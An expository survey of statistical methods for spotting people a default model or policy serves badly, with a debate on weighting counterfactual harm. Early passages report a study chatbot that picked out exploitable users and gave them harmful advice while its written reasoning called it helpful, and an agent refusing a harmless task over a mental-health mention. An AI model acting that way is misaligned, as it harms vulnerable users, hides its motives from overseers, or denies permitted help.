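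Adapting to a user can make a system less safe even when the system isn't optimizing for their approval. A model that gives stereotyped advice, such as telling an autistic user to stay home, may well be optimizing for that user's interests, but with a crude estimate of them. An agent that refuses a harmless task because the user mentioned their mental health is unlikely to win approval and doesn't serve the user's interests either. Adapting to users also reduces their privacy, even if every answer is exactly what they need.

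In these cases, what a system infers from facts about the user should be checked separately from its goal, because a system with the right goal can still draw the wrong conclusion from a true fact. Autism is weak evidence about whether a particular person would enjoy a party. A user's opinion of Austin is good evidence of their taste in philosophy but very little evidence about Austin. A system can also use a correct conclusion for the wrong goal, as the chatbot did when it correctly identified exploitable users.

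Developers can't find out whose interests a model is serving by asking it. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

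## Methods for flagging people a model was not built for

A developer has to find exceptions before protecting them, but most detection methods measure proxies, such as whether a person looks unusual or whether a model's predictions about them are unreliable. A high score flags the person as someone the default may not suit. The table sorts 1,000 imaginary users by how they look to a system and how well the default serves them.

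| | Default serves them well | Default serves them badly |
|---|---|---|
| Looks typical | 910, such as a healthy adult who asks about fasting | 40, such as a user who asks about fasting and doesn't mention an eating disorder |
| Looks unusual | 40, such as a patient with a rare blood type | 10, such as a patient whose rare disease makes a common drug dangerous |

A perfect detector of unusual people would flag 50 of these users. Of those, 10 would be exceptions and 40 would be flagged needlessly, and the detector would miss 40 of the 50 exceptions. These numbers are invented, but no detector of unusual people can find exceptions who look typical. Some of these exceptions share a common, visible feature that the default ignores, like the tenth of patients whom the blood test put in group B. A developer can find them by estimating treatment effects separately for each group. The others, who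 have no such feature, are hidden exceptions.

### Distance and density scores

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the data a model learned from. When the input describes a person, the target is an out-of-population individual. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance. The developer describes each person in the training data by a list of numbers *x*, then calculates the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. A new person's squared distance is

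*d*²(*x*) = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ).

If the training data contain several classes, such as different diagnoses, the score is the distance to the nearest class. The system flags anyone whose score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.8. Someone two standard deviations above average in both has a squared distance of 4.4. Someone just as tall but two standard deviations below average in weight has a squared distance of 40, because that combination is much rarer.

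Other detectors measure the distance from a person to their nearest neighbors in the data, or estimate how dense the data are around that person. An autoencoder compresses each record and then rebuilds it, usually with larger errors for records unlike those it was trained on. The simplest method flags people for whom the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its top answer, is low.

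In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) compared 24 detectors on two databases of intensive care patients. They measured the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random outsider than to a random patient of the kind the model was built for, so guessing would give 50 percent. The table shows three of the detectors. The last two worked with the same type of neural network.

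| Outsiders to flag | Autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients from the other database | 99.8% | 99.7% | 19.5% |
| Patients first admitted to other care units | 79.4% | 74.0% | 65.0% |
| Patients aged 70 or under, after training on older ones | 56.8% | 55.4% | 53.9% |
| Patients of other ethnicities, after training on white ones | 55.1% | 58.4% | 51.3% |

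Distance scores easily separated out records from a different database but could barely distinguish patients by age or ethnicity. This is not necessarily a problem, since patients of different ages may have similar measurements and the model may serve them equally well. A developer who knows that the training data included nobody under 70 can also check the patient's age directly.

The 19.5 percent is more worrying because it means the network was usually more confident about outsiders than about the kind of patient it had learned from. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* (2026) also found confidence insufficient. On the same measure, a distance-based score was 95.7 percent accurate at separating 907 sarcomas from the brain tumors a classifier had been trained on. The classifier's confidence varied widely among the outsiders, so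 low confidence alone would have missed some of them.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a larger model or more data won't fix such failures, because a classifier learns only the features that help with its own task. They trained one to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance would flag dogs. It scored 53.7 percent, barely better than guessing, because the classifier had not learned the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

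Li and colleagues also distinguish being unusual from being hard to classify. A patient with very common symptoms may be equally likely to have either of two diseases, so the model's uncertainty is appropriate even though the patient is typical. An unusual patient can still get a confident diagnosis, whether right or wrong. Neither score measures whether another action would serve the patient better.

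### Checking whether similar people received both actions

Even when a person resembles thousands of others in the data, the data can be useless for choosing between the default and an alternative. If doctors gave the same drug to every patient like this person, there is no record of how such patients fare without it. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap.

Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, define overlap by two conditions. For people with features *x*, the chance of having received each action *t* must exceed some minimum ε:

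P(*T* = *t* | *X* = *x*) > ε for every *t*.

The person must also fall within the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the people studied, such as 98 percent. This condition is needed because a fitted model produces a probability for anybody. It might estimate that a 95-year-old had a 50 percent chance of getting the drug, even though nobody in the data was over 70.

Their algorithm, OverRule, has three steps.

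1. It finds simple rules that describe where most of the people in the data are, such as "under 70 and not pregnant".
2. Within that region, it fits a model of who received which action and marks the people who had a reasonable chance of each.
3. It finds simple rules that describe the marked people.

A doctor can read the rules and check whether the next patient satisfies them. In several applications, these short rules identified the region of overlap about as accurately as black-box methods.

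Overlap sometimes fails by chance, when the data happen to include too few people of one kind, and more data would help. It can also fail by design, as in the example in *Add-On Regimes and Their Relevance for Quantifying the Effects of Opioid-Sparing Treatments* (2025) of adding an anti-inflammatory painkiller to an opioid. Heart failure is a reason not to prescribe these painkillers, and if doctors never give them to patients with heart failure, no amount of hospital data will show how the drugs would affect those patients. Some methods check for overlap themselves, such as the decision tree in *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024), which divides people into groups and gives no effect estimate for groups in which one treatment is too rare.

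An overlap check addresses the choice between actions more directly than a distance score does, but it detects only missing evidence and doesn't show whether anyone is being harmed. The heart failure patients, for example, may be getting exactly the right care. If a chatbot gives everyone the same advice, every user fails the check, because the logs contain no cases where someone got different advice.

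### Disagreement between models

Developers usually deploy one model, although they could have trained many others that were just as accurate. If those models give a person different predictions, the decision about that person depends partly on which model the developer happened to choose. The set of nearly equally good models is called a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. It contains every model *h* whose average loss *L*(*h*) is within ε of the best:

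*L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(*h*\*) + ε.

Listing all these models is usually impractical. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) instead measures self-consistency. A developer draws many samples of equal size from the training data, trains a model on each in the same way, and asks all of them about the same person. Self-consistency is the chance that two of these models, picked at random, agree:

SC(*x*) = P(*hᵢ*(*x*) = *hⱼ*(*x*)).

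If ten models all predict that a defendant will reoffend, self-consistency, the share of pairs of models that agree, is 100 percent. If nine do, 36 of the 45 pairs agree, or 80 percent. If the models split five to five, only 20 pairs agree, or 44 percent, and the prediction is close to arbitrary. A system can flag everyone for whom self-consistency is below a chosen level. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a combined model that withholds its predictions for the people it flags.

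Similarly accurate models disagree more on some problems than on others. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied records of more than 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons, where a risk score has supported decisions since 2009. The models agreed about individual inmates much more often than in the theoretical worst case. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work in which predictions differed between models most for people near the line between two decisions, and disproportionately for members of minority groups.

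Agreement between models is weak evidence that a prediction is right, because models trained on the same data can share the same mistake. In the clinic that gives all its patients the same tablet, a model trained on almost any sample of them would choose 10 milligrams for everyone, so self-consistency would be close to 100 percent even for the ten patients who need 20 milligrams.

### Conformal prediction

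Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a range or set of answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed average rate, called the coverage. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain the simplest version, split conformal prediction, which works with any model. For example, a doctor could use it to get a range with 90 percent coverage for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure.

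1. The developer fits a model to some of the patients and holds out the rest, say 99 of them.
2. For each held-out patient, the developer calculates the error *Rᵢ* = |*Yᵢ* − μ̂(*Xᵢ*)|, the distance between the actual result *Yᵢ* and the model's prediction μ̂(*Xᵢ*).
3. The developer sorts the *n* errors and takes the one at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the desired coverage. Here that is 0.9 × 100, so the 90th smallest error. Call it *q*.
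4. The range for a new patient with features *x* runs from μ̂(*x*) − *q* to μ̂(*x*) + *q*.

If *q* is 6 points and the model predicts a drop of 12, the range is 6 to 18. The guarantee requires only that the new patient be interchangeable with the held-out ones, as if all had been drawn at random from the same population. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is among the 90 smallest is 90 percent.

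This basic version gives everyone a range of the same width, so a developer can't use the width to flag people. Other versions widen the range where the model's errors tend to be larger, or list several possible diagnoses when one isn't enough. A developer can then flag people with wide ranges or long lists.

The 90 percent coverage is an average over people. Suppose coverage is 92.5 percent for 95 percent of patients and 42.5 percent for the rest. Overall coverage is then 0.95 × 92.5 + 0.05 × 42.5 = 90 percent, but the range is wrong for most patients in the smaller group. Barber and colleagues note that coverage could be zero for everyone under 25 if it were high enough for older patients.

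### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for each individual

A patient would prefer a guarantee that holds for people with their own features:

P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*x*) | *X* = *x*) ≥ 1 − α for almost every *x*,

where *C*(*x*) is the range for someone with features *x*. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, proved by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, that rules this out. If a method satisfies the condition for every possible population, its ranges must be infinitely wide on average. (The exception is for feature values that a measurable share of people have exactly.)

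The theorem holds because, when features include precise measurements, no one in the data matches the new patient exactly. Without assumptions, the developer can't rule out that people with this exact combination of features respond differently from everyone similar. The only range guaranteed to contain the patient's outcome is therefore one that includes every possible outcome. A developer can avoid this problem by assuming that similar people have similar outcomes, but that assumption may be false for a patient who is an exception.

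Even a method that met this condition would not protect hidden exceptions, because its coverage guarantee would hold only on average among people with the same observed features.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker goal, 95 percent coverage within every group that makes up at least 10 percent of the population. One crude solution is to raise overall coverage to 99.5 percent, so that at most 0.5 percent of the population gets a wrong range. Even if all of those people belong to a single group that makes up 10 percent of the population, they are only 5 percent of that group. The ranges would usually be extremely wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if the guarantee has to hold for every such group in every population.

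### Guarantees for chosen groups

Useful guarantees are possible if developers name the groups in advance. The Mondrian method divides people into separate groups and calculates *q* within each. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) also allows overlapping groups, such as women and people over 60. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantees to people who belong only partly to a group and to groups defined partly by the outcome.

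Coverage is still difficult to guarantee for small groups. In one guarantee from *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), the possible shortfall in a group's coverage is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population, so a group one-tenth the size has a possible shortfall ten times as large.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, tested a single range for everyone and a separate range for each group on forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease would progress. A single range covers too few members of a group in which very large errors are more common, and more data doesn't help. Separate ranges fail when a group is small. If the developer sets a group's range using the *k*th smallest error among *n* members, the chance that it covers a new member is *k*/(*n* + 1). With nine people, even the largest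 error gives only 90 percent coverage, and reaching 95 percent takes at least 19 people.

The table shows some results for one model, with a target of 95 percent.

| Group | One range for everyone | Separate range for the group | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the *APOE4* risk gene | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| More severe impairment | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |
| Men | 97.8% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

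For the first two groups, separate ranges did worse than a single population-wide range, although they were meant to protect small groups. The combined method calibrates by group but pools more of the data and never makes a range narrower than the population-wide one. Its ranges for these two groups were about 1.6 times as wide as the population-wide range. These figures come from only 40 to 45 visits per group.

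Across two sets of patients, Zhong and colleagues found that high-risk groups had too little coverage in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target. They attribute all 57 failures to population-wide ranges in the abstract, but their detailed results show that many came from calibrating small groups separately. Coverage for groups defined by sex, age, education and race was on target on average, but it fell about 5 points short for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points short for people with little education.

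Developers can also audit coverage afterwards. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) describes a model with 90 percent coverage overall. With 4,000 cases, an auditor could say with 95 percent confidence that coverage was at least 80.2 percent in every subgroup spanning a certain width of the input, and at least 83 percent in subgroups twice as wide.

Equal coverage doesn't make the predictions equally useful. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people made decisions using conformal sets. Equalizing coverage across groups increased the disparity in their decisions, while equalizing set size reduced it. A likely reason is that a model that predicts poorly for a group needs a longer list of answers to reach the same coverage, and a longer list is less helpful.

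### When abstaining widens the gap

A system can also abstain, withholding its prediction and leaving the decision to a person. Most systems do this when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Abstaining usually raises average accuracy on the remaining cases, but accuracy on those cases may fall for some groups.

| Group | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong | Accuracy on everyone | Accuracy after abstaining |
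|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (900) | 800 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 95.6% | 98.8% |
| Minority (100) | 20 | 30 | 35 | 15 | 55.0% | 40.0% |
| Everyone | 820 | 40 | 95 | 45 | 91.5% | 95.3% |

Overall accuracy rises by almost four points, while the minority's falls by 15, because so many of the minority's confident predictions are wrong.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real data. They trained models on five datasets that contained misleading correlations. One dataset was of chest X-rays, in which the models looked for fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead. It may then confidently miss patients who have fluid but no tube, whom doctors most need to find because they may be undiagnosed.

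Average accuracy improved on all five datasets as the models abstained more. On a dataset of celebrity photos, accuracy for the worst-served group fell. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 65 to 75 percent and for the next-worst from 77 to 95 percent, which widened the gap between them from 12 to 20 points.

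Models trained to be about equally accurate for every group did much better, and abstaining then improved accuracy for all groups. However, this training requires group labels, which developers often don't have.

In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) found no setting that fixed the problem everywhere. They had image models answer about 80 percent of cases and decline the rest. On pictures of birds against land or water, with one common confidence score, the share of cases answered was 13 to 22 percentage points lower in the least-served group than overall. Another score cut this gap to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second dataset, switching to that score did little to narrow the gap for one of the three models, and it raised the error rate in the worst group by 5 to 7 points for all three.

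In medicine, letting a model abstain when its confidence is low may not help even on average. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested a model on 25 clinical conditions and found that removing low-confidence cases did not improve the results as expected for many of them. The problem was worse where the model misjudged the probability that a patient had the condition, which was often less common than not having it.

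A developer can instead set a limit on the error rate for each group. But a group for which the model makes more errors will then get fewer answers, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that withholds both uncertain predictions and those likely to be unfair. It missed fewer positive cases among women and Black people, but its accuracy improved slightly less than with abstaining on uncertainty alone.

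The benefit also depends on what happens to people for whom the model abstains. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that loan applicants from groups with little credit history may face slower manual reviews more often. In an experiment with 259 clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding inaccurate predictions made treatment decisions more accurate than showing them. But the clinicians still had more false negatives than when they worked without AI.

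### Asking for more and measuring more

All these methods calculate a score from what the system already observes, so none of them can find hidden exceptions. That requires new information.

The simplest way to get missing information about a person is to ask, as RAISE does, or to order a test. Whether a new measurement is worth having depends on how accurate it is and how much the effect of the action varies with what it measures. *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?* (Opocher, 2026) proves that adding a noisy measurement to a rule can worsen the rule's worst-case performance, because measurement error leads to mistakes about individuals and a more complicated rule needs more data to learn.

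Opocher applied this to an experiment that gave cash to small business owners in rural India. The owners' business skill affected how much they gained, but ordinary records didn't show that skill. The researchers who ran the experiment had asked owners to rank one another. Using these rankings to decide who should get the cash raised average welfare by 3 or 5 percent (the paper gives both figures) and made the program less likely to do more harm than good.

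Each owner's score averaged the opinions of five people. With the same number of owners, fewer rankers would have produced a smaller gain. But on a limited budget, it was better to use two rankers and spend the rest on a larger experiment. A chatbot developer faces a similar choice between asking each user more questions and collecting data from more users.

### Watching one person over time

If nothing observed beforehand identifies a person as an exception, their response to the default policy might. A patient who wears a glucose monitor while trying a new diet can see whether their blood sugar drops dangerously low, even if nobody knows the cause.

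*Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* (Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues, 2020) defends studies that compare a person only with themselves. The number of measurements is what matters statistically, so one person measured a hundred times can provide good evidence about that person. Stable traits such as sex or a chronic illness can't distort the comparison because they don't change during the study. Before one patient with depression relapsed, negative moods began to persist longer from one measurement to the next, which suggests that such tracking might give early warning.

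Monitoring can still mislead. People often start a treatment when they feel worst and would have improved anyway, so they credit the treatment for the recovery. They may also blame a diet for an unrelated illness that began the same week. A warning based on outcomes comes only after something has started to go wrong, which is too late if the first bad outcome is a heart attack.

### Single-patient trials

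A single-patient or *n*-of-1 trial comes closer to measuring an individual treatment effect. The patient alternates between a drug and a placebo in random order. Ideally, the trial has several pairs of periods, and neither the patient nor the doctor knows which treatment the patient is taking in each period. Afterwards, the doctor compares the patient's outcomes on the drug with those on the placebo.

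Suppose a patient completes *m* pairs of treatment periods, each with one period on the drug and one on placebo in random order. If the drug makes no difference, the chance that the drug period is better in every pair is 1/2ᵐ. With three pairs this chance is 12.5 percent, so such a result could easily be luck. With six pairs it is 1.6 percent. The average difference between the paired periods estimates how much the drug helps this patient.

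Zuidersma and colleagues argue that a single-patient trial comes close to the ideal experiment of going back in time and trying the other treatment. Its main weakness is that the patient may have changed between treatments. They consider this less serious than the usual assumption in group trials that different people are comparable. Single-patient trials also often include people whom larger trials would exclude, for whom a population-level policy has the least evidence.

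The method suits a stable, long-lasting condition and a treatment whose effects appear quickly and wear off. It works for painkillers, but it can't test a vaccine, an operation, or a year in a new arithmetic program. Even a suitable drug may take a long time to test. If an antidepressant needs six weeks to work, six pairs of six-week periods would take 72 weeks. Some questions are too dangerous to test this way, such as whether fasting causes a relapse in a person with an eating disorder.

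### Inferring vulnerability from a conversation

A chatbot may be able to notice that something is wrong before the user says so. For example, a user with an eating disorder might ask several questions in a row about calories or mention feeling guilty after a meal.

The two error rates that matter for such a detector are the share of vulnerable users it misses and the share of other users it wrongly flags. Few published figures exist for either. An experiment by Williams and colleagues provides an indirect estimate. Their chatbot had to judge from the conversation whom it could exploit, and it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 percent of conversations with other users.

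Suppose a protective system had the same rates and 20 of its 1,000 users were vulnerable. It would correctly flag 15 of them, miss 5, and wrongly flag 196 other people, so only about 7 percent of its flags would be right. Nobody trained that chatbot to detect vulnerability, so a system built for the purpose might do much better. But when few users are vulnerable, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

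Most recent tests measure how chatbots respond to vulnerable users, which depends only partly on detecting the vulnerability. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found more concerning behavior in conversations with simulated users who had a psychological vulnerability than with those who had none. A chatbot might behave badly because it failed to detect the vulnerability, or because it detected it and responded poorly.

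*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* uses simulated users who vary in suicide risk, across four levels from none to immediate, and in how openly they disclose it. Because the researchers set each user's risk in advance, the design could in principle show how often a chatbot misses risk in users who disclose little and how often it flags risk that isn't there.

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for mental health conversations, assumes that recognizing one explicit crisis is not enough. A user may make an ambiguous remark that the chatbot never returns to, or their circumstances may change while the chatbot keeps giving the same advice. A detector that checks each message separately could miss both. Judging the whole conversation would help with users who give several weak clues, but not with someone who asks a single neutral question about fasting and leaves.

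## Whether a good average can justify harm to one person

Developers can often learn only that a default harms some people, not which ones. Someone then has to decide whether to apply it anyway. Statisticians disagree about whether a doctor facing the same choice about a drug should count a death the drug causes as worse than a death it fails to prevent. A separate debate, mostly about bail, loans and prison sentences, concerns what a decision-maker owes a person before applying a rule to them.

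### The case for counting harm separately

The imaginary drug in Mueller and Pearl's example, which raises recovery from 21 to 49 percent, helps 49 men in 100 and harms 21, but helps 28 women in 100 and harms none. They conclude that a woman should take it without hesitation, but that a man faces a real decision. Their argument has four steps:

1. A treatment decision is about one patient, so what matters is how the treatment would affect that patient.
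2. Two treatments with the same average effect can harm very different numbers of people.
3. The chance of killing a patient who would have recovered untreated counts against a treatment, beyond its effect on the recovery rate.
4. Researchers can estimate that chance by combining a trial with data on people who chose for themselves.

A doctor should therefore weigh the probability of harm as well as the average effect.

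To show that patients care about this probability, Mueller and Pearl imagine a drug that temporarily relieves pain and leaves the death rate at 10 percent. They argue that everyone would consider the drug safe if it changed nobody's survival. If it instead saved 10 percent of patients and killed another 10 percent, people in mild pain would avoid it, but people in unbearable pain might still take it.

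But a patient who can't tell which group they belong to has a 10 percent chance of dying with or without the drug. Someone who cares only about survival and pain should take the drug in both cases. A patient has reason to refuse it only if they also care whether the drug would be the cause of their death.

### What the extra weight costs

Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". Suppose a doctor treats patients only if the share helped, *B*, is greater than the share harmed, *H*, multiplied by a weight *w*. Since *B* − *H* is the average treatment effect, this is the same as treating when

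ATE > (*w* − 1) × *H*.

If *w* is 1, the right side is zero and the doctor follows the average. With a larger weight, the doctor may reject a drug that saves more people than it kills. For the men in the example, this happens once *w* exceeds 49/21, or about 2.3. Dawid and Senn use a weight of 3, so the men go untreated, and 21 in 100 recover instead of 49.

The argument for following the average starts from the premise that doctors should want as many patients as possible to recover. Among patients who look alike to the doctor, treating whenever the average effect is positive produces the most recoveries. Any rule that gives different advice therefore leads to more deaths. The second step is a mathematical fact, so anyone who wants to give harm extra weight has to deny that the number of recoveries is all that matters.

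One argument that a good average cannot justify harm to one person appeals to the medical principle "first, do no harm". Some statisticians take this to mean that killing a patient with a drug is worse than letting one die by withholding it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, note that withholding the drug from a patient it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to a patient it would save. The statisticians give more weight to a death from the drug because they regard it as something the doctor causes, and a death without the drug as something the doctor merely allows.

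The weight on harm also favors whatever doctors already do, because Sawant and Stensrud measure harm against the existing standard of care. If the standard is no treatment, introducing the drug helps 49 men in 100 and harms 21, and a weight of 3 rules it out. If the drug is already standard, withdrawing it helps 21 and harms 49, so the same weight rules that out too. The recovery rate would therefore be 21 percent if the standard was no treatment and 49 percent if it was the drug.

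### Harms that nobody can observe

Dawid and Senn also doubt that the harmed patients are a real group. To say that a man killed by the drug would have recovered without it assumes that his outcomes with and without the drug both already had definite values. They think this assumption makes sense only if the present state of the universe determines its entire future.

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) responds to this objection with a compromise in which outcomes can be partly a matter of chance. Watson and Beckers prove that, without further assumptions, a model of this kind gives the same limits on the share of people harmed as the deterministic model. Talking about counterfactual harm therefore does not require believing that everything is fixed in advance.

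Sarvet and Stensrud point out that nobody could compare two policies by this standard just by looking at their results. A hospital that has counted how many of its patients recovered still can't tell how many of those who died would have lived under the other treatment.

The estimates also depend on the fragile assumption that the people in the trial and the people in the survey are alike. Dawid and Senn give the example of TARGET, a study of arthritis drugs. Some of its centers compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen, under nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two parts still differed in important ways at the start, and even the results for lumiracoxib differed. A trial and a market survey are likely to have much less in common than the two parts of TARGET did.

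### Asking the patient

In Mueller and Pearl's example, men who would choose the drug never recover without it, and men who would avoid it never recover with it. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) therefore proposes using each patient's own intention as a feature, like a blood test result. The table applies both rules to the same figures, with harm counted three times in the last column.

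| Patients | Recover with the drug | Recover without it | Helped per 100 | Harmed per 100 | Follow the average | Triple the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 49% | 21% | 28 | 0 | treat | treat |
| All men | 49% | 21% | 49 | 21 | treat | don't treat |
| Men who would choose the drug | 70% | 0% | 70 | 0 | treat | treat |
| Men who would avoid the drug | 0% | 70% | 0 | 70 | don't treat | don't treat |

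The rules differ only for men whose doctor doesn't know whether they would choose to take the drug. If doctors ask and follow the answer, 70 percent of men recover, compared with 49 percent when every man gets the drug. Asking identifies the men who would avoid the drug, and they are exceptions to the default of treating everyone.

Sarvet and Stensrud prove in general that, when researchers can properly combine the two kinds of data, an analysis of counterfactual harm detects harm exactly when an ordinary comparison of averages, split by intention, does. In their view, counterfactual reasoning is therefore unnecessary for detecting harm. The ordinary comparison also shows which group is at risk.

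The theorem doesn't show what a doctor should do when they can't ask the patient. If a man arrives unconscious, a doctor who follows the average will still treat him, but one who gives harm triple weight won't. Real patients are also unlikely to be so good at avoiding the treatment that would kill them, so doctors will usually learn much less from their intentions.

### Whether the preference is consistent

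In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) test the extra weight on a choice between two games, one with a 1/6 chance of death and the other with a 1/7 chance. Suppose the rule counts the lives saved by each choice, meaning players who survive but would have died in the other game, and gives a life saved by choosing the 1/7 game half the weight of one saved by choosing the 1/6 game. If the results are independent, choosing the 1/6 game saves the player with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, and choosing the 1/7 game does so with probability 6/7 × 1/6 = 6/42. Halving the second figure gives 3/42, so the rule recommends the 1/6 game, even though it is more likely to kill the player.

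Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers can support a sensible choice in another setting. Suppose 6/7 of defendants would avoid rearrest if a judge set cash bail, and 5/6 would avoid it if the judge released them. If each defendant's outcome under bail is independent of their outcome under release, bail prevents rearrest for about 14 percent of defendants and causes it for about 12 percent. A judge who thinks the state should be especially reluctant to cause harm might choose release, despite the slightly higher rearrest rate.

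This example is only partly convincing, because cash bail can put people in jail before trial, and a judge can weigh that harm without asking who would otherwise have stayed out of trouble. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary utility function with a large enough penalty for one option would reverse the choice in the same way.

With three treatments, minimizing counterfactual harm can also produce a circular ranking. Sawant and Stensrud construct an example with tuberculosis (TB), in which the numbers in brackets rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

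| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die within a year (1) | 5/6 still have latent TB (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant TB (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant TB (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who keeps switching to the less harmful option would end up back at the start. If the doctor instead takes the average of the ranks, all three treatments score 3.5. (The ranks are only an illustration, since most people would consider death much more than one step worse than drug resistance.)

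Koch and colleagues accept that such circles can arise when a doctor compares treatments two at a time. They prove that the preferences are consistent when defined over complete sets of potential outcomes, including the ones that never happen. Gelman wrote in a 2026 blog post about the paper that he still doesn't "see the appeal" of such preferences. The proof shows that the preferences can be coherent, but they can still be bad ones for a doctor to impose on patients who would rather maximize their chance of survival.

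Koch and Imai (2026) prove in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that a trial provides enough information to apply a rule of this kind only if the loss is additive, meaning a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. An extra penalty for killing someone who would otherwise have recovered is not additive, because it depends on two potential outcomes for the same person. When there are only two options, every additive loss ranks policies in the same order as some ordinary loss. So without further assumptions, a counterfactual rule for choosing between a drug and no drug either needs information that no trial can provide or leads to the same choice as an ordinary rule.

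With three options, a policy that accounts for regret can differ from any that an ordinary loss would recommend. Suppose a judge can release a defendant, supervise them or detain them until trial, and regrets detaining someone who would have committed no crime under a milder option. Estimating that regret requires only the success rate of each option taken separately.

Dawid and Senn have the better argument when a doctor is choosing between two treatments and can learn nothing more about the patient. An estimate of how many people a treatment harms is still useful, because it gives a rough idea of how much another question or test might help.

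### The right to be an exception

Sarvet and Stensrud doubt that doctors understand "do no harm" as a ban on counterfactual harm. When two treatments do equally well in trials, a doctor may prescribe either, even if each would kill some patients whom the other would save. In medical ethics, the standard is whether the doctor took due care, given what was known at the time.

Cen and Raghavan apply a similar standard to rules learned from data. They argue that people have a right to be an exception to such a rule, for these reasons:

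1. Every learned rule has exceptions, who are in that position through no fault of their own.
2. Usually nobody can identify them in advance. A decision-maker who could do so would correct the rule.
3. A rule's accuracy is an average, so it can't establish that the rule suits a particular person.
4. Some decisions do serious harm to the people they are about.
5. Each person deserves respect as a distinct individual.

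They argue that a decision-maker therefore should not presume that the rule fits the person. Before inflicting harm, the decision-maker must take enough care to be confident that the person is not an exception, and greater possible harm requires more care. A cursory check may be enough for a minor decision, but when the stakes are high, the decision-maker should start by presuming that the person is an exception.

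That presumption makes more sense as a burden of proof than as a prediction, which would be false because most people are not exceptions. Courts presume that defendants are innocent, even if most of them turn out to be guilty, because the prosecution should have to justify the punishment.

The fifth reason rests on dignity, which appears in constitutions and human rights law. Cen and Raghavan admit that dignity is too vague to enforce by itself, since people have invoked it on opposite sides of the same dispute. They therefore propose that a decision-maker consider harm, individualization and uncertainty, which are more definite.

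### Why more information is not enough

The decision-maker first considers the harm each possible decision could do. Individualization is how much relevant information about the person the rule uses. A lending rule that considers age, address and occupation is more individualized than one that considers only age and address. Uncertainty is how much doubt remains about the outcome, and the decision-maker must judge whether that doubt is acceptable given the harm.

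Cen and Raghavan call doubt epistemic if more information can reduce it. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's temperature improves if it uses today's temperature as well as past years' records. But the wind may still change overnight in a way nobody can predict today, and they call this remaining doubt aleatoric. No extra feature can remove it, and adding features can even increase uncertainty, because fewer past cases match the person on all of them.

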